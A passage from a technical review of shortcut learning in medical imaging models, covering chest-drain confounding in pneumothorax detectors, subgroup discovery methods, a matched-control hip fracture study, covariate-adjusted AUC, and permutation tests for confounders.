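A true within-stratum comparison would report only A_DD and A_NN. Suppose a model detects only the drain, and 13% of controls have one. Against the shared pool of controls, its AUC is 0.93 for treated patients and 0.43 for untreated ones. Within each stratum, its AUC is 0.5, so the gap disappears and the model is clearly no better than chance. A gap measured against a shared pool shows only that drained cases get higher scores than undrained ones, which could be because of the drain or because their disease is more visible.

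In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with new models and new labels. They trained on up to 24,000 images from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and tested on 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 without. The AUC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax cases had drains, 0.77 when none did, and 0.81 with an even mix. On NIH images the same models scored 0.81, 0.66 and 0.74. None of the controls had a drain, so only the figures for untreated patients (0.77 and 0.66) are true within-stratum AUCs. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images narrowed the gap between the all-drain and no-drain AUCs on CheXpert only from 0.104 to 0.080.

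Newer models, trained on X-rays paired with written reports, show a similar pattern. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them on NIH images, and five did better on pneumothorax cases with drains than on those without. The exception, CXR-CLIP, detected pneumothorax no better than chance on another dataset, so it can hardly be called robust.

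In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one of the six more closely and divided the controls by drain as well. A simple classifier on MedCLIP's features scored 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. A drain can't help rank images that all have one, so the features seem to hold a good deal of other information about pneumothorax. However, the drain labels for the controls may be unreliable. They came from an automatic detector that found drains in 46% of the controls, which seems far too high, and missed a drain in three of the five images the team inspected. If many labels are wrong, each stratum contains controls both with and without drains, and the comparison becomes more like one that uses a shared pool of controls.

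When both subgroups of cases are compared with the same controls, the overall AUC must be the average of the two subgroup AUCs, weighted by each subgroup's share of the cases. The 2019 figures don't fit this. If 80% of cases had drains, the overall AUC should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, but the reported value is 0.87. The three AUCs are consistent with a share of about 60%, and Pedersen and colleagues count drains in 63% of the positive images in the NIH's standard test set. The 80% may be too high, or Oakden-Rayner and colleagues may have split the controls too, in which case the average need not hold. Either way, the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't depend on the 80% figure.

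Their other comparison is less reliable. Positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct, was 0.90 for cases with drains and 0.60 for cases without. If both figures include the same false alarms, and cases without drains are a quarter as common as cases with them, the value would fall from 0.90 to 0.69 even for a model that detected both equally well.

### CheXNet on patients with and without tubes

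Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, ran another public version of CheXNet on 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital. They had labels for drains in both cases and controls, and for the size of each pneumothorax. Drains appeared in 73.3% of the cases and 13.1% of the controls. By the formula used earlier for portable machines, a classifier based only on the presence of a drain would have an AUC of 0.80. CheXNet's AUC ranged from 0.722 to 0.818, depending on pneumothorax size.

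The team then varied whether the cases or the controls had chest drains. The AUC was between 0.801 and 0.875 when only the cases had drains, but fell to between 0.483 and 0.593 when only the controls did. Even for untreated pneumothoraces more than 2 cm deep, the largest group, the AUC was only 0.550, which is not significantly better than chance.

Pneumothorax size cannot explain this, because each of these AUCs covers a single size band. The untreated and treated cases in Munich were also similar in size, with 43% of untreated and 41% of treated cases under 1 cm, and 30% and 27% over 2 cm. Untreated cases could still be smaller in the NIH data, since doctors elsewhere may choose differently which patients to drain.

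A second group of patients comes closer to how a hospital would use a detector. Their 563 upright X-rays came from the emergency unit and were all free of tubes and other foreign material. CheXNet's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.719, compared with 0.964 for trainee radiologists and 0.837 for trainee doctors from other specialties.

Better training labels can shrink the gap. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, compared two prototypes on 3,062 Munich X-rays. The first was trained with hand-drawn outlines of the pneumothorax on 47% of the positive images, and its AUC was 0.767 for cases with drains and 0.601 for cases without. The second had outlines on every positive image, and the AUCs rose to 0.892 and 0.831. It also trained on images from more hospitals, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement. The AUCs with and without drains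 again share one pool of controls. Rueckel and colleagues caution that some of these controls may be wrongly labelled negative, because a patient with a drain may still have a little air in the chest that no X-ray can show.

A model that leans on the drain may still have learned something about the lungs. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, deliberately trained a network on data in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain and most controls did not. Its AUC was 0.995 when drain and disease agreed and 0.23 when they disagreed. They then corrected the scores separately for images with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. To move a score from a group's prevalence π_g to a common prevalence π*, one multiplies its odds:

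new odds = old odds × [π* / (1 − π*)] / [π_g / (1 − π_g)].

Suppose 75% of patients with drains and 25% of patients without them have a pneumothorax. A score of 0.75 for an image with a drain, or 0.25 for an image without one, then only matches the base rate for that group. With π* set to 50%, both scores become 0.5.

After a correction of this kind, the AUC was 0.73 whether or not the presence of a drain matched the presence of disease. The correction shifts the groups' scores relative to each other but preserves the ranking within each group, so it cannot have added information about the lungs. The scores already contained that information, but the effect of the drain had obscured it. The test set had only 100 images, and the drain labels came from an imperfect detector. The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

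### Finding strata without a record

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem "hidden stratification", in which a class such as "pneumothorax" contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs very differently. They describe three ways to find these subgroups.

Experts can list the important subgroups beforehand and label the test set accordingly. On hip X-rays from Adelaide, this showed that a detector with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% found only 90.0% of subtle fractures. The method misses any subgroup that no one thought to list, and expert time is expensive. Later teams found cheaper ways to label drains. Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, collected 3,500 labels from people without medical training, whose agreement with experts ranged from moderate to almost perfect. *Beyond Distribution Shift*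 (2023) used radiology reports from another hospital to train a drain detector, applied it to the NIH images and closely reproduced the 2019 result.

A second method is to read the model's errors and look for a pattern, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains. This method needs no list, but it depends on what the reader notices, and a rare subgroup may contribute too few errors to stand out.

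The third approach is to let an algorithm form the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the features from the network's last layer for all pneumothorax cases and applied k-means clustering, which sorts images into k groups around k average points. They tried k from 2 to 5 and looked for a pair of clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of the low-error cluster and 17% of the high-error one. They put the overall share at 80%, so only the high-error cluster differed much from the average.

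The same procedure failed on MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. The model performed well on metal hardware (AUC 0.98) and worse on degenerative joint disease (0.76), yet the clusters barely separated them. Hardware made up 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, while joint disease made up 12% and 8%. Even the successful test on drains was an easy one, because the researchers already knew which feature to count.

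### Automated discovery of failing subgroups

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, looked for shortcuts that nobody had listed. They clustered diseased and control images separately, and picked the best and worst clusters by the average squared difference between the model's probability and the true label. For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, they identified ECG cables as a possible shortcut from the images. Among controls, cables appeared in 95% of the images they labelled from the worst cluster and 10% from the best. Among atelectasis cases, cables appeared in 50% from the worst cluster and 99% from the best. One would expect this pattern if cables raise the model's score, but the team did not test this by adding or removing cables.

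The pneumothorax model's scores were higher with a drain among both cases and controls, which is good evidence that it relied on drains. Drains also explained much of a known difference in accuracy between men and women. In CheXpert, 23.0% of male controls and 14.7% of female controls had a drain. Once the researchers equalised the share of drains, the difference in AUC between the sexes was no longer significant.

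Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested DOMINO, a method that clusters images using the diagnostic model's predictions and features from a separate, general-purpose model. They added two artefacts to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Without using labels for the tag, DOMINO found the failures it caused. On unaltered X-rays, DOMINO found subgroups in which a detector of enlarged hearts was less than 60% accurate, compared with around 90% in most subgroups. Grouping by recorded attributes such as age and sex revealed no subgroup with accuracy that low.

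However, a subgroup can have low accuracy without a hidden artefact. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that, in the same collection, the share of enlarged hearts ranged from 8% to 61% across 15 discovered subgroups, but only from 10% to 24% across recorded ones. A model that never diagnosed the condition would be 92% accurate in the discovered subgroup with the lowest share and 39% accurate in the one with the highest. On skin images, Bissoto and colleagues found a subgroup of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions with 5% accuracy, so the model must have called nearly all the benign ones malignant. DOMINO groups images partly by prediction, so it can put false alarms in one subgroup even if they have nothing else in common.

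Someone also has to work out what the images in a subgroup have in common. The subgroups that Bissoto and colleagues found in chest X-rays did not match any recorded attribute well, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that such groups may be "clinically opaque". Sometimes the shared feature is obvious. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), the sampled images from one failing CheXpert subgroup were all frontal views and those from another were all side views. But CheXpert already records the view, so ordinary stratification could have checked it.

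In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) look for explanations of a classifier's failures in the words of radiology reports. They trained pneumothorax classifiers on data with a planted link between medical devices and the absence of pneumothorax, and their method found words such as "tube" and "line". The clustering added less. Images from the planted failure group made up 47% of all misclassified images. In the best subgroup found by clustering, they made up on average 57% of the ten most typical images, or 64% when the method also used recorded metadata.

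### Clustering by frequency

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that clustering learned features can miss acquisition effects altogether. Training encourages a network to ignore variation that doesn't help with the task, so its features may suppress the very irregularities that cause its errors. They cluster the images by frequency content instead. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine grain. If S(u, v) is the strength of the wave with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v, they compute

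P(r) = the average of S(u, v) over all (u, v) with √(u² + v²) = r.

Each image gets a curve that depends on properties such as sharpness and noise, and images with similarly shaped curves go in the same group.

The researchers trained networks on CheXpert to detect three conditions, not including pneumothorax, and also tested them on three other collections. AUC varied more between frequency clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and share of disease, sometimes nearly twice as much. For fluid around the lungs in the NIH images, the worst cluster had an AUC of 0.645, while groups by age, sex and view all fell between 0.82 and 0.86. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers picked the cluster for its low AUC. The AUC for images too unusual to fit any cluster differed from that for the full test set by 0.103 on average, compared with 0.077 and 0.053 for images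 flagged by two existing outlier detectors. In two of the nine comparisons, the networks had a higher AUC on the unusual images, so an unusual spectrum is not a reliable sign of failure.

The study did not compare frequency clusters with clusters of learned features, so its main argument remains untested. The argument is also weakest for shortcuts, because training favours keeping information about an artefact that predicts the label. The foundation models in the previous section did keep information about hospital and manufacturer. Frequency analysis seems better suited to artefacts that degrade images without predicting the disease.

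Averaging over all directions would probably miss a chest drain, because the drain is a thin object in one part of the image and averaging discards its position and orientation. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* reports that localised shortcuts and diffuse ones, such as noise, show up at different depths of a network. Pedersen and colleagues saw hints of this in MedCLIP. Its confidence on images with and without drains diverged only from the 13th of 16 blocks. A pattern that might reflect scanner noise appeared at the third block, although one of the two scanners had supplied only four positive cases. Methods that cluster only the last layer's features may therefore be better at finding shortcuts based on drains than those based on scanners.

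## A hip fracture detector tested on matched patients

The pneumothorax studies had no record of the drains, whereas a study of hip fractures recorded too many variables to stratify on. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 19 facts about each X-ray besides whether it showed a fracture. Even if each fact had only two possible values, there would be 2¹⁹ = 524,288 strata, and the test set had 207 images with a fracture. Matching avoids this problem because it requires only that the patients without a fracture resemble those with one.

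### What the X-rays revealed besides the fracture

The team gathered 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. Of these X-rays, 779 (about 3%) had a fracture label. Five of the other variables described the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall, the last two taken from the X-ray order. The remaining 14 were hospital process variables, which describe the patient's care, such as the scanner, the department, the technician, the radiation dose and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

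The fracture model was simple. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and ran it through Inception-v3, a network trained on everyday photographs, to get 2,048 features. They reduced these to ten numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most from image to image. A logistic regression turned a weighted sum of the ten numbers into a probability of fracture. The team reduced each of the other 19 variables to two values and built models for them in the same way.

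All 20 models did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for telling apart the two most common scanner models, 0.98 for the manufacturer, 0.79 for a priority order and 0.78 for fracture. Fifteen of the 19 other variables were associated with fracture across the whole dataset, and the other four were associated with it on at least one scanner. Hospital process variables alone, with no image, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89. The dataset was therefore confounded and the images contained information about the confounders, but it was still unclear whether the fracture model relied on them.

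### Choosing controls that resemble the cases

To find a match, the team computed a dissimilarity between every fracture image i and every non-fracture image j, using Gower's method. For a numerical variable such as age, the method divides the difference between the two patients by the variable's range. For a category such as the scanner, it assigns 0 if the two agree and 1 if they don't. The dissimilarity is the average over all K variables:

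d(i, j) = (1/K) Σ_k d_k(i, j).

The team then matched each fracture in turn to the closest remaining control. They did this three times, matching on age and sex only, on all five patient variables, and on the patient and hospital process variables together. The third set of variables included only those known when the image was taken. A fourth test set used random controls to check that the smaller sample did not itself change the AUC.

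The AUCs below are from the 2019 paper. The other two columns are based on error counts from the team's 2018 preprint, *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*. The preprint's table gives an AUC of 0.53 in the last row.

| Controls | AUC | Fractures detected | False alarms among controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,763 in the test set | 0.78 | 74% | 26% |
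| Random | 0.77 | 75% | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 34% |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
| Matched on patient and hospital process variables | 0.52 | 74% | 63% |

With full matching, the model was no better than chance (95% confidence interval for the AUC 0.46 to 0.58). Each test set had 207 fracture images, and the model detected about three quarters of them in every set. The AUC fell because the model raised more false alarms as the records of the patients without fractures became more similar to those of the fracture patients.

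Matching on age and sex alone would have missed the problem almost completely. When Badgeley and colleagues also matched on symptoms, the odds of fracture became equal on the two main scanners, even though they had not yet matched on scanner. Patients who have fallen probably go to different departments than other patients do, and those departments have different scanners. Some of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may therefore be due to the scanner rather than the patient's body.

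### What an AUC on matched patients estimates

In epidemiology, matching controls to cases does not remove confounding by itself. *Analysis of matched case-control studies* (Pearce, 2016) gives the example of a study of poverty and death that uses a living sibling as the control for each person who died. Poverty runs in families, so the two groups would be about equally poor, and poverty would seem harmless. In the paper's numerical example, an exposure doubles the odds of disease among people of the same age. After matching on age, the crude odds ratio is 1.68, and it returns to 2.00 only when the analysis also adjusts for age.

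Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, warn of the same problem with diagnostic tests. An ROC curve plots the share of diseased cases detected against the share of false alarms as the threshold for a positive call moves. An ordinary curve uses one threshold for everybody. The covariate-adjusted curve gives each value of the covariate Z its own threshold c_Z(t), set so that a share t of the controls with that value are false alarms:

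AROC(t) = P(Y_D > c_Z(t)),

where Y_D is the score of a diseased case and Z is that case's covariate value. The area under this curve is the probability that a diseased case scores higher than a control with the same covariate value, as Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, put it. In the notation of the pneumonia section, it is

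adjusted AUC = Σ_g p_g A_gg.

This is stratification followed by an average of the strata's AUCs, weighted by each stratum's share of the diseased cases. For the pneumonia model trained on two hospitals, the weighted average is 0.916 × 0.805 + 0.084 × 0.733 = 0.80, compared with a pooled AUC of 0.931.

Badgeley and colleagues calculated ordinary AUCs on their matched sets. An ordinary AUC compares every fracture with every control, not just its own match, and Janes and Pepe point out that this biases the result downwards. Matching on the scanner means that each machine supplies the same share of the fractures as of the controls. In pairs from two different machines, any effect of the machine on the score therefore raises the fracture's score relative to the control's as often as it lowers it, so these pairs pull the AUC towards 0.5.

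The fully matched set had images from six scanners, which allows a rough calculation of how large the bias could be. Suppose each scanner supplied a sixth of the images and scores from different scanners never overlapped. Only a sixth of the pairs would then compare images from the same scanner, and the model would get exactly half of the others right:

AUC = (1/6) × A + (5/6) × 0.5,

where A is the AUC within a scanner. An AUC of 0.52 would mean that A was 0.62. Even an A of 0.78 would give an overall AUC of 0.55, inside the reported confidence interval. Real scores probably overlapped a good deal, so the bias was probably much smaller, but 0.52 is likely to be somewhat too low as an estimate of how well the model ranks similar patients.

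The adjusted AUC avoids this bias and doesn't require matching. Investigators can model how the score depends on the covariates among all the controls, find each case's percentile among controls with the same covariate values, and average the percentiles. In this study, the method would have used 5,763 controls instead of 204. The software package *ROCnReg* (2020) implements several versions of it. *Estimating the receiver operating characteristic curve in studies that match controls* (Fan, Pepe and Seymour, 2013) gives a simpler calculation for imaging studies that have already matched.

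An adjusted AUC does not measure how well a test performs in the whole population. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012), in *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, found that matched studies can grossly understate that performance, especially when the test result is closely correlated with the matching factors. In a test for shortcuts this is intended, because the aim is to remove any performance that comes from the matching factors.

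### Did the model see the fracture?

Badgeley and colleagues concluded that the model predicted fractures through the associated variables "rather than directly measuring the image features of fracture". Chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 0.78 to 0.52, but the interval around 0.52 is probably too narrow, because the standard formula treats every image as independent and the 411 images in the fully matched set came from only 186 patients. The set with random controls had 275 patients, and most of its 209 control images must have come from different people, so the 207 fracture images probably came from fewer than 100 patients.

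Missing records are not a good explanation either. The department was unknown for about a third of the images. The team treated "missing" as a separate category, and filled in missing numbers with the median or, for body mass index, a predicted value. Incomplete records make the matching less accurate, which leaves some confounding in place. That would normally keep the AUC above 0.5, so better records would probably have lowered it further.

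The matched controls may have been harder to classify. Their doctors had often ordered the X-ray urgently, and some may have had old fractures or badly worn joints. A fracture can itself lead to an urgent order, since a doctor who sees a shortened leg after a fall will want an image quickly. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* warns that matching on steps between disease and diagnosis makes a valid marker look worse than it is. But a control matched on urgency still has an unbroken hip, so a model that detects the break should lose some of its accuracy on these patients, but not almost all of it. If radiologists read the same 411 images, their results would show how much harder the controls were.

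The design of the model matters more. Its ten inputs were the directions in which whole X-rays vary most, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. A thin fracture line changes few pixels, so it contributes almost nothing to that variation, and shrinking the image to 299 pixels across may also have erased it. The network's parameters were learned from everyday photographs and stayed fixed. To detect fractures, the team fitted only a regression on the ten inputs. The model may well have been unable to detect fractures, but mainly because its inputs had lost the information needed to do so. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a network trained in full on hip X-rays would learn.

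Adding the image to the patient and hospital process variables raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91, which seems to contradict the idea that the detector was completely blind to fractures. The image contained something that the records did not, but that could have been either the fracture or the identity of the scanner in cases where the record was blank. The baseline also looks weak, because the hospital process variables had a higher AUC alone (0.89) than with the patient variables added (0.87), and adding the image to the hospital process variables alone brought no improvement. Janes and Pepe caution that a marker's adjusted accuracy can be high when it adds little to other variables, and vice versa.

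### A detector that passed the same test

The team repeated the matching on a much stronger model, which Gale, Carneiro and colleagues had trained on hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (2017) reported an AUC of 0.994 for the model. Two of its developers, Gale and Oakden-Rayner, also worked on the matching study. In the matching test, the AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls (p = 0.14 for the difference).

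Badgeley and colleagues offer several explanations for the contrast:

- The Adelaide model had far more fractures to learn from. About 12% of its 45,492 training images showed one, which is more than 5,000, compared with 572 in New York.
- In New York, software inferred the labels from radiologists' notes. In Adelaide, researchers combined radiology reports with surgical records, and a radiologist checked the doubtful cases.
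- The Adelaide system first found the hip joint and cropped the image to it, which removed the edges where markers and text appear. It kept this region at 1024 × 1024 pixels.
- Fracture had weaker links with the hospital process variables in Adelaide, perhaps because the New York images came from a wider range of departments.

The last explanation needs a qualification. The paper describes the Adelaide patients as emergency patients, but according to Gale and colleagues only the test set was limited to them. The training images also included inpatients and outpatients, so the Adelaide model could have learned differences between departments, although using them could not have improved its test results.

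No experiment separated these explanations, since the two models differed in all of these ways at once. But Gale and colleagues compared their network with pre-trained ones that needed smaller images, and those had an AUC only 0.035 lower. Resolution and pre-training therefore don't seem to explain most of the gap between 0.99 and 0.78. The cropping, the better labels, the extra fractures and the absence of a ten-number bottleneck are all still plausible explanations.

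The Adelaide records also had fewer variables to match on and did not include the scanner model, which the New York images revealed most clearly. However, a hidden shortcut is unlikely to explain much of an AUC as high as 0.994, which means that the model misranked only 0.6% of pairs of one patient with a fracture and one without. Even if only a fifth of the pairs were imaged on the same scanner, and all the misranked pairs were among them, the AUC within scanners would still be 1 − 0.006/0.2 = 0.97. A scanner shortcut could explain much of the performance only if patients with and without fractures hardly ever shared a machine, which is unlikely in one emergency department.

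Later tests support this. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tried the model on 81 hip X-rays from Stanford and found an AUC of 0.980 (0.931 to 1.000). They also found faults that matching had not revealed. The balance between missed fractures and false alarms shifted substantially, so the threshold chosen in Adelaide no longer suited the Stanford images. The model also made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease.

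### Is it an error to use context?

A model can legitimately use context such as a patient's age. Older people break their hips more often, and a doctor who ignored age would be a worse doctor. If the aim is the most accurate probability and the model works without a human, anything that predicts fracture is useful, as Badgeley and colleagues accept.

They object to the hidden use of context when a clinician combines the score with other information. Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture, and an urgent order after a fall triples the odds, which raises the probability to about 8%. Now suppose the image model has detected only the urgency, from the scanner and the patient's position, and gives a score that implies three times the usual odds. A clinician who takes this for new evidence will multiply by three again and arrive at 22%, counting the suspicion behind the urgent order twice.

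The team simulated this with a naive Bayes model, which combines sources of evidence as if they were independent. They compared it with a joint model fitted to all the sources together, which can learn how they overlap. With the image and the patient variables, naive Bayes had an AUC of 0.84 and the joint model 0.86 (p = 0.01). With the hospital process variables added, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91 (p = 0.004).

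These differences are small, and naive Bayes still did better than the same variables without the image (0.79 and 0.87). By this measure, a clinician would gain from the image model even while counting some evidence twice. But the AUC is poorly suited to detecting the harm from this double counting. In the example above, the probability for every patient with an urgent order rises from 8% to 22%, but the ranking of patients doesn't change, so the AUC doesn't either. The probability does become less accurate, and a doctor deciding whether to order an MRI after a normal X-ray needs an accurate one. Naive Bayes is also only a stand-in for a clinician, and real doctors may give the model's score more or less weight.

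Whether context is legitimate also depends on how stable its link to fracture is. Age is linked to fracture in much the same way in most hospitals, but the link between scanner and fracture can vanish when a department buys a new machine. Matching removes the contribution of every matched variable, whether or not its link to fracture is stable, so investigators have to decide which contributions they want to remove. Badgeley and colleagues suggest giving the model the context as separate inputs, so that a doctor can see how much of the predicted risk comes from the image and how much from context such as the patient's age.

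### Matching in recent studies

Badgeley and colleagues trained their model on confounded data and tested it on matched data to find out whether it had learned a shortcut. Several recent studies also match patients before training, which is meant to stop the model from learning one.

Karimov, Zaim Gökbay and Baş (2026), in *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, used matching to study tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect that doctors usually find in infancy. Children scanned for other reasons tend to be older, so a model could do well by recognising small bodies. The team used one scanner and one image reconstruction setting, and paired 42 patients with 42 controls of the same sex and nearly the same age. The AUC was 0.829 (0.74 to 0.91). They did not train a version on unmatched children, so the effect of the matching is unknown. The groups also differed in the reason for the scan,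 and were not matched on body size or the scanner's tube voltage.

*Integrating Multimodal Neuroimaging and Physical-Health Markers for Autism Spectrum Disorder* takes a similar approach with brain scans.

In the autism study, researchers matched children on age, gender and race or ethnicity, separately within the training and validation data. They repeated the random matching many times so that the result would not depend on a single selection of controls.

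*Interpretable multi-center machine learning model driven by facial image features* describes a model that estimates the risk of lung cancer from photographs of the face. Its developers retrained it on 461 patients with lung cancer and 461 with benign nodules, matched on age and sex, and got AUCs between 0.81 and 0.82 in cross-validation. Smoking could still explain these results despite the matching, since it ages the skin and causes lung cancer. If so, a doctor who already takes the patient's smoking into account could count it twice by also using the model's estimate.

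Wang's 2025 study of chest X-rays is closer to the hip fracture test because it matched or reweighted only the test patients. Researchers have also resampled test sets to study race. Those working on brain scans have used permutation tests, which can check for a measured confounder without discarding most of the controls.

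## Brain scan models and permutation tests for a measured confounder

Unlike matching, permutation tests can use all the patients. They shuffle one variable many times, in a way that should make no difference if the suspected bias is absent. They then check whether the real data look different from the shuffled data.

### Two questions about a finished model

Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, describes two tests of this kind. They need three values for each patient: the true label y, the model's score ŷ and the suspected confounder c.

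Because diseased patients should score higher anyway, the partial confounder test asks whether scores still depend on the confounder among patients with the same label. Its null hypothesis is that they do not:

P(ŷ, c | y) = P(ŷ | y) P(c | y).

The full confounder test swaps the roles of label and confounder. Its null hypothesis is that the scores are independent of the label among patients with the same value of c, so that the confounder accounts for everything the model gets right. A significant result is therefore evidence that the model does not rely entirely on the confounder, whereas in the partial test it is evidence of confounding.

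| Test | Null hypothesis | What a significant result means | What a non-significant result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | Scores are independent of the confounder, given the label | Scores depend on the confounder in a way the label does not explain | The dependence may be too weak to detect in this sample, or the model may rely on a different confounder |
| Full | Scores are independent of the label, given the confounder | The model predicts something about the label that this confounder does not explain | The model may rely on the confounder alone, or the sample may be too small to show what else it has learned |

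Both tests formalise checks from earlier sections. The full test corresponds to computing an AUC within one hospital, as Zech and colleagues did, and the partial test to comparing the scores of healthy patients with and without a chest drain.

### How the partial test shuffles the confounder

With a yes/no label, one could shuffle the machines among the diseased patients and, separately, among the healthy ones. With a continuous label, such as an intelligence score, hardly any two people share a value, so there is almost nobody to swap with. *Toward Scalable and Valid Conditional Independence Testing with Spectral Representations* (2025) describes a theorem by Shah and Peters that a test limiting false positives for every possible conditionally independent distribution has no power to detect any dependence. A useful test therefore has to make some assumption about the data.

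Spisak makes the assumption about how the confounder relates to the label, and makes none about the distribution of the scores. This is a sensible choice for machine learning, where scores often have odd distributions. The test has four steps:

1. Estimate q(c | y), the distribution of the confounder given the label. For a numerical confounder, Spisak fits a smooth curve with normally distributed errors. For a categorical one, such as the scanner, he uses a multinomial logistic regression, which gives each category a probability.
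2. Put the patients into random pairs and decide for each pair whether to swap their confounder values. The odds of a swap are the likelihood of the two confounder values if exchanged, given the patients' labels, divided by their likelihood if left in place. Both likelihoods come from q. Fifty rounds with new pairs produce one shuffled copy of the confounder.
3. Make 1,000 such copies. Compute R², the share of variance explained, between the model's scores and each copy, and between the scores and the real confounder.
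4. The p-value is the share of copies with an R² at least as large as the real one.

Suppose 80% of diseased patients and 30% of healthy ones have a portable X-ray. If the test pairs a diseased patient who has a portable image with a healthy patient who has a fixed one, the odds that they swap machine labels are (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.11, a probability of about 10%. Two diseased patients swap labels half the time. The shuffled copies of the labels therefore keep the link between machine and disease, but lose any link between machine and score that disease doesn't explain.

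The full test works in the same way, except that it shuffles the labels and needs a model of the label given the confounder.

In simulations with 1,000 people, the partial test had at least 94% power to detect a confounder that explained about 4% of the variance in the scores. With 100 people, the confounder had to explain about 12% of the variance for power to reach 75% to 98%. False positives stayed near the intended 5% unless the distributions were extremely skewed. A partial Spearman correlation, a common and simpler choice, gave too many false positives even when the data departed only slightly from a normal distribution.

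### Shuffling the labels and training again

Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, built new tools on restricted permutation, a standard technique that shuffles the labels within each level of the confounder. If the confounder is sex, patients swap labels only with others of the same sex. This preserves the association between sex and disease but breaks the direct link between the features and the label. The researcher then trains a new model on the shuffled labels, measures its AUC on shuffled test labels, and repeats the whole procedure many times.

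These AUCs are first used to check whether the original model learned anything about the disease itself. In one simulation with strong confounding, the AUCs after shuffling centred near 0.9, but the original model reached about 0.98, so it had also learned something about the disease. In another, where the disease had no effect on the features, the original AUC of about 0.75 was well within the shuffled range (p = 0.59).

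This is close to the question that the full confounder test addresses, but it concerns a training procedure rather than one finished model. Retraining a large imaging network hundreds of times would also take a lot of computation, whereas Spisak's tests need only the scores.

The second use is to measure how much the model learned from the confounder, by how far the average shuffled AUC lies above 0.5. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, tried this on phone recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease walking for 30 seconds. Their classifiers had AUCs just above 0.81. Shuffling within age and sex groups gave AUCs centred around 0.7, and the team estimated that the AUC without confounding would be about 0.66. When they matched participants on age and sex, the shuffled AUCs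 fell to around 0.5.

A year later, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, showed that this second use is generally biased. Let θ_XA be the effect of the confounder on a feature, θ_XY the effect of the disease on that feature, and θ_AY the association between confounder and disease, all in standardised units. In a linear model the confounder contributes θ_XA θ_AY to the association between feature and label. The average after restricted shuffling is instead

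θ_XA θ_AY + θ_XY θ_AY².

The extra term vanishes only if the disease has no effect on the feature or no association with the confounder.

A constructed example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, with portable images for 80% and 30% of them as before, and that the images show the disease perfectly but contain no information about the machine. After shuffling within each type of machine, 63% of the patients who receive a disease label really have the disease, compared with 37% of the others. A model retrained on these labels can therefore reach an AUC of 0.63 by recognising the disease, and the method would wrongly indicate that it had learned to recognise the machine. The 2018 simulations could not reveal this error because they included no case in which the confounder was associated with the disease but had no effect on the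 features.

The 2019 paper recommends testing the scores directly for conditional independence, as Spisak later did with a more robust test. It also explains why a significant partial test does not mean that the confounder inflated a model's performance. In a sample matched on age, age does not predict the disease. But older people still walk more slowly, so the scores will probably still depend on age within each group. This dependence adds noise to the scores without giving the model an unfair advantage.

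### Four confounders in brain connectivity models

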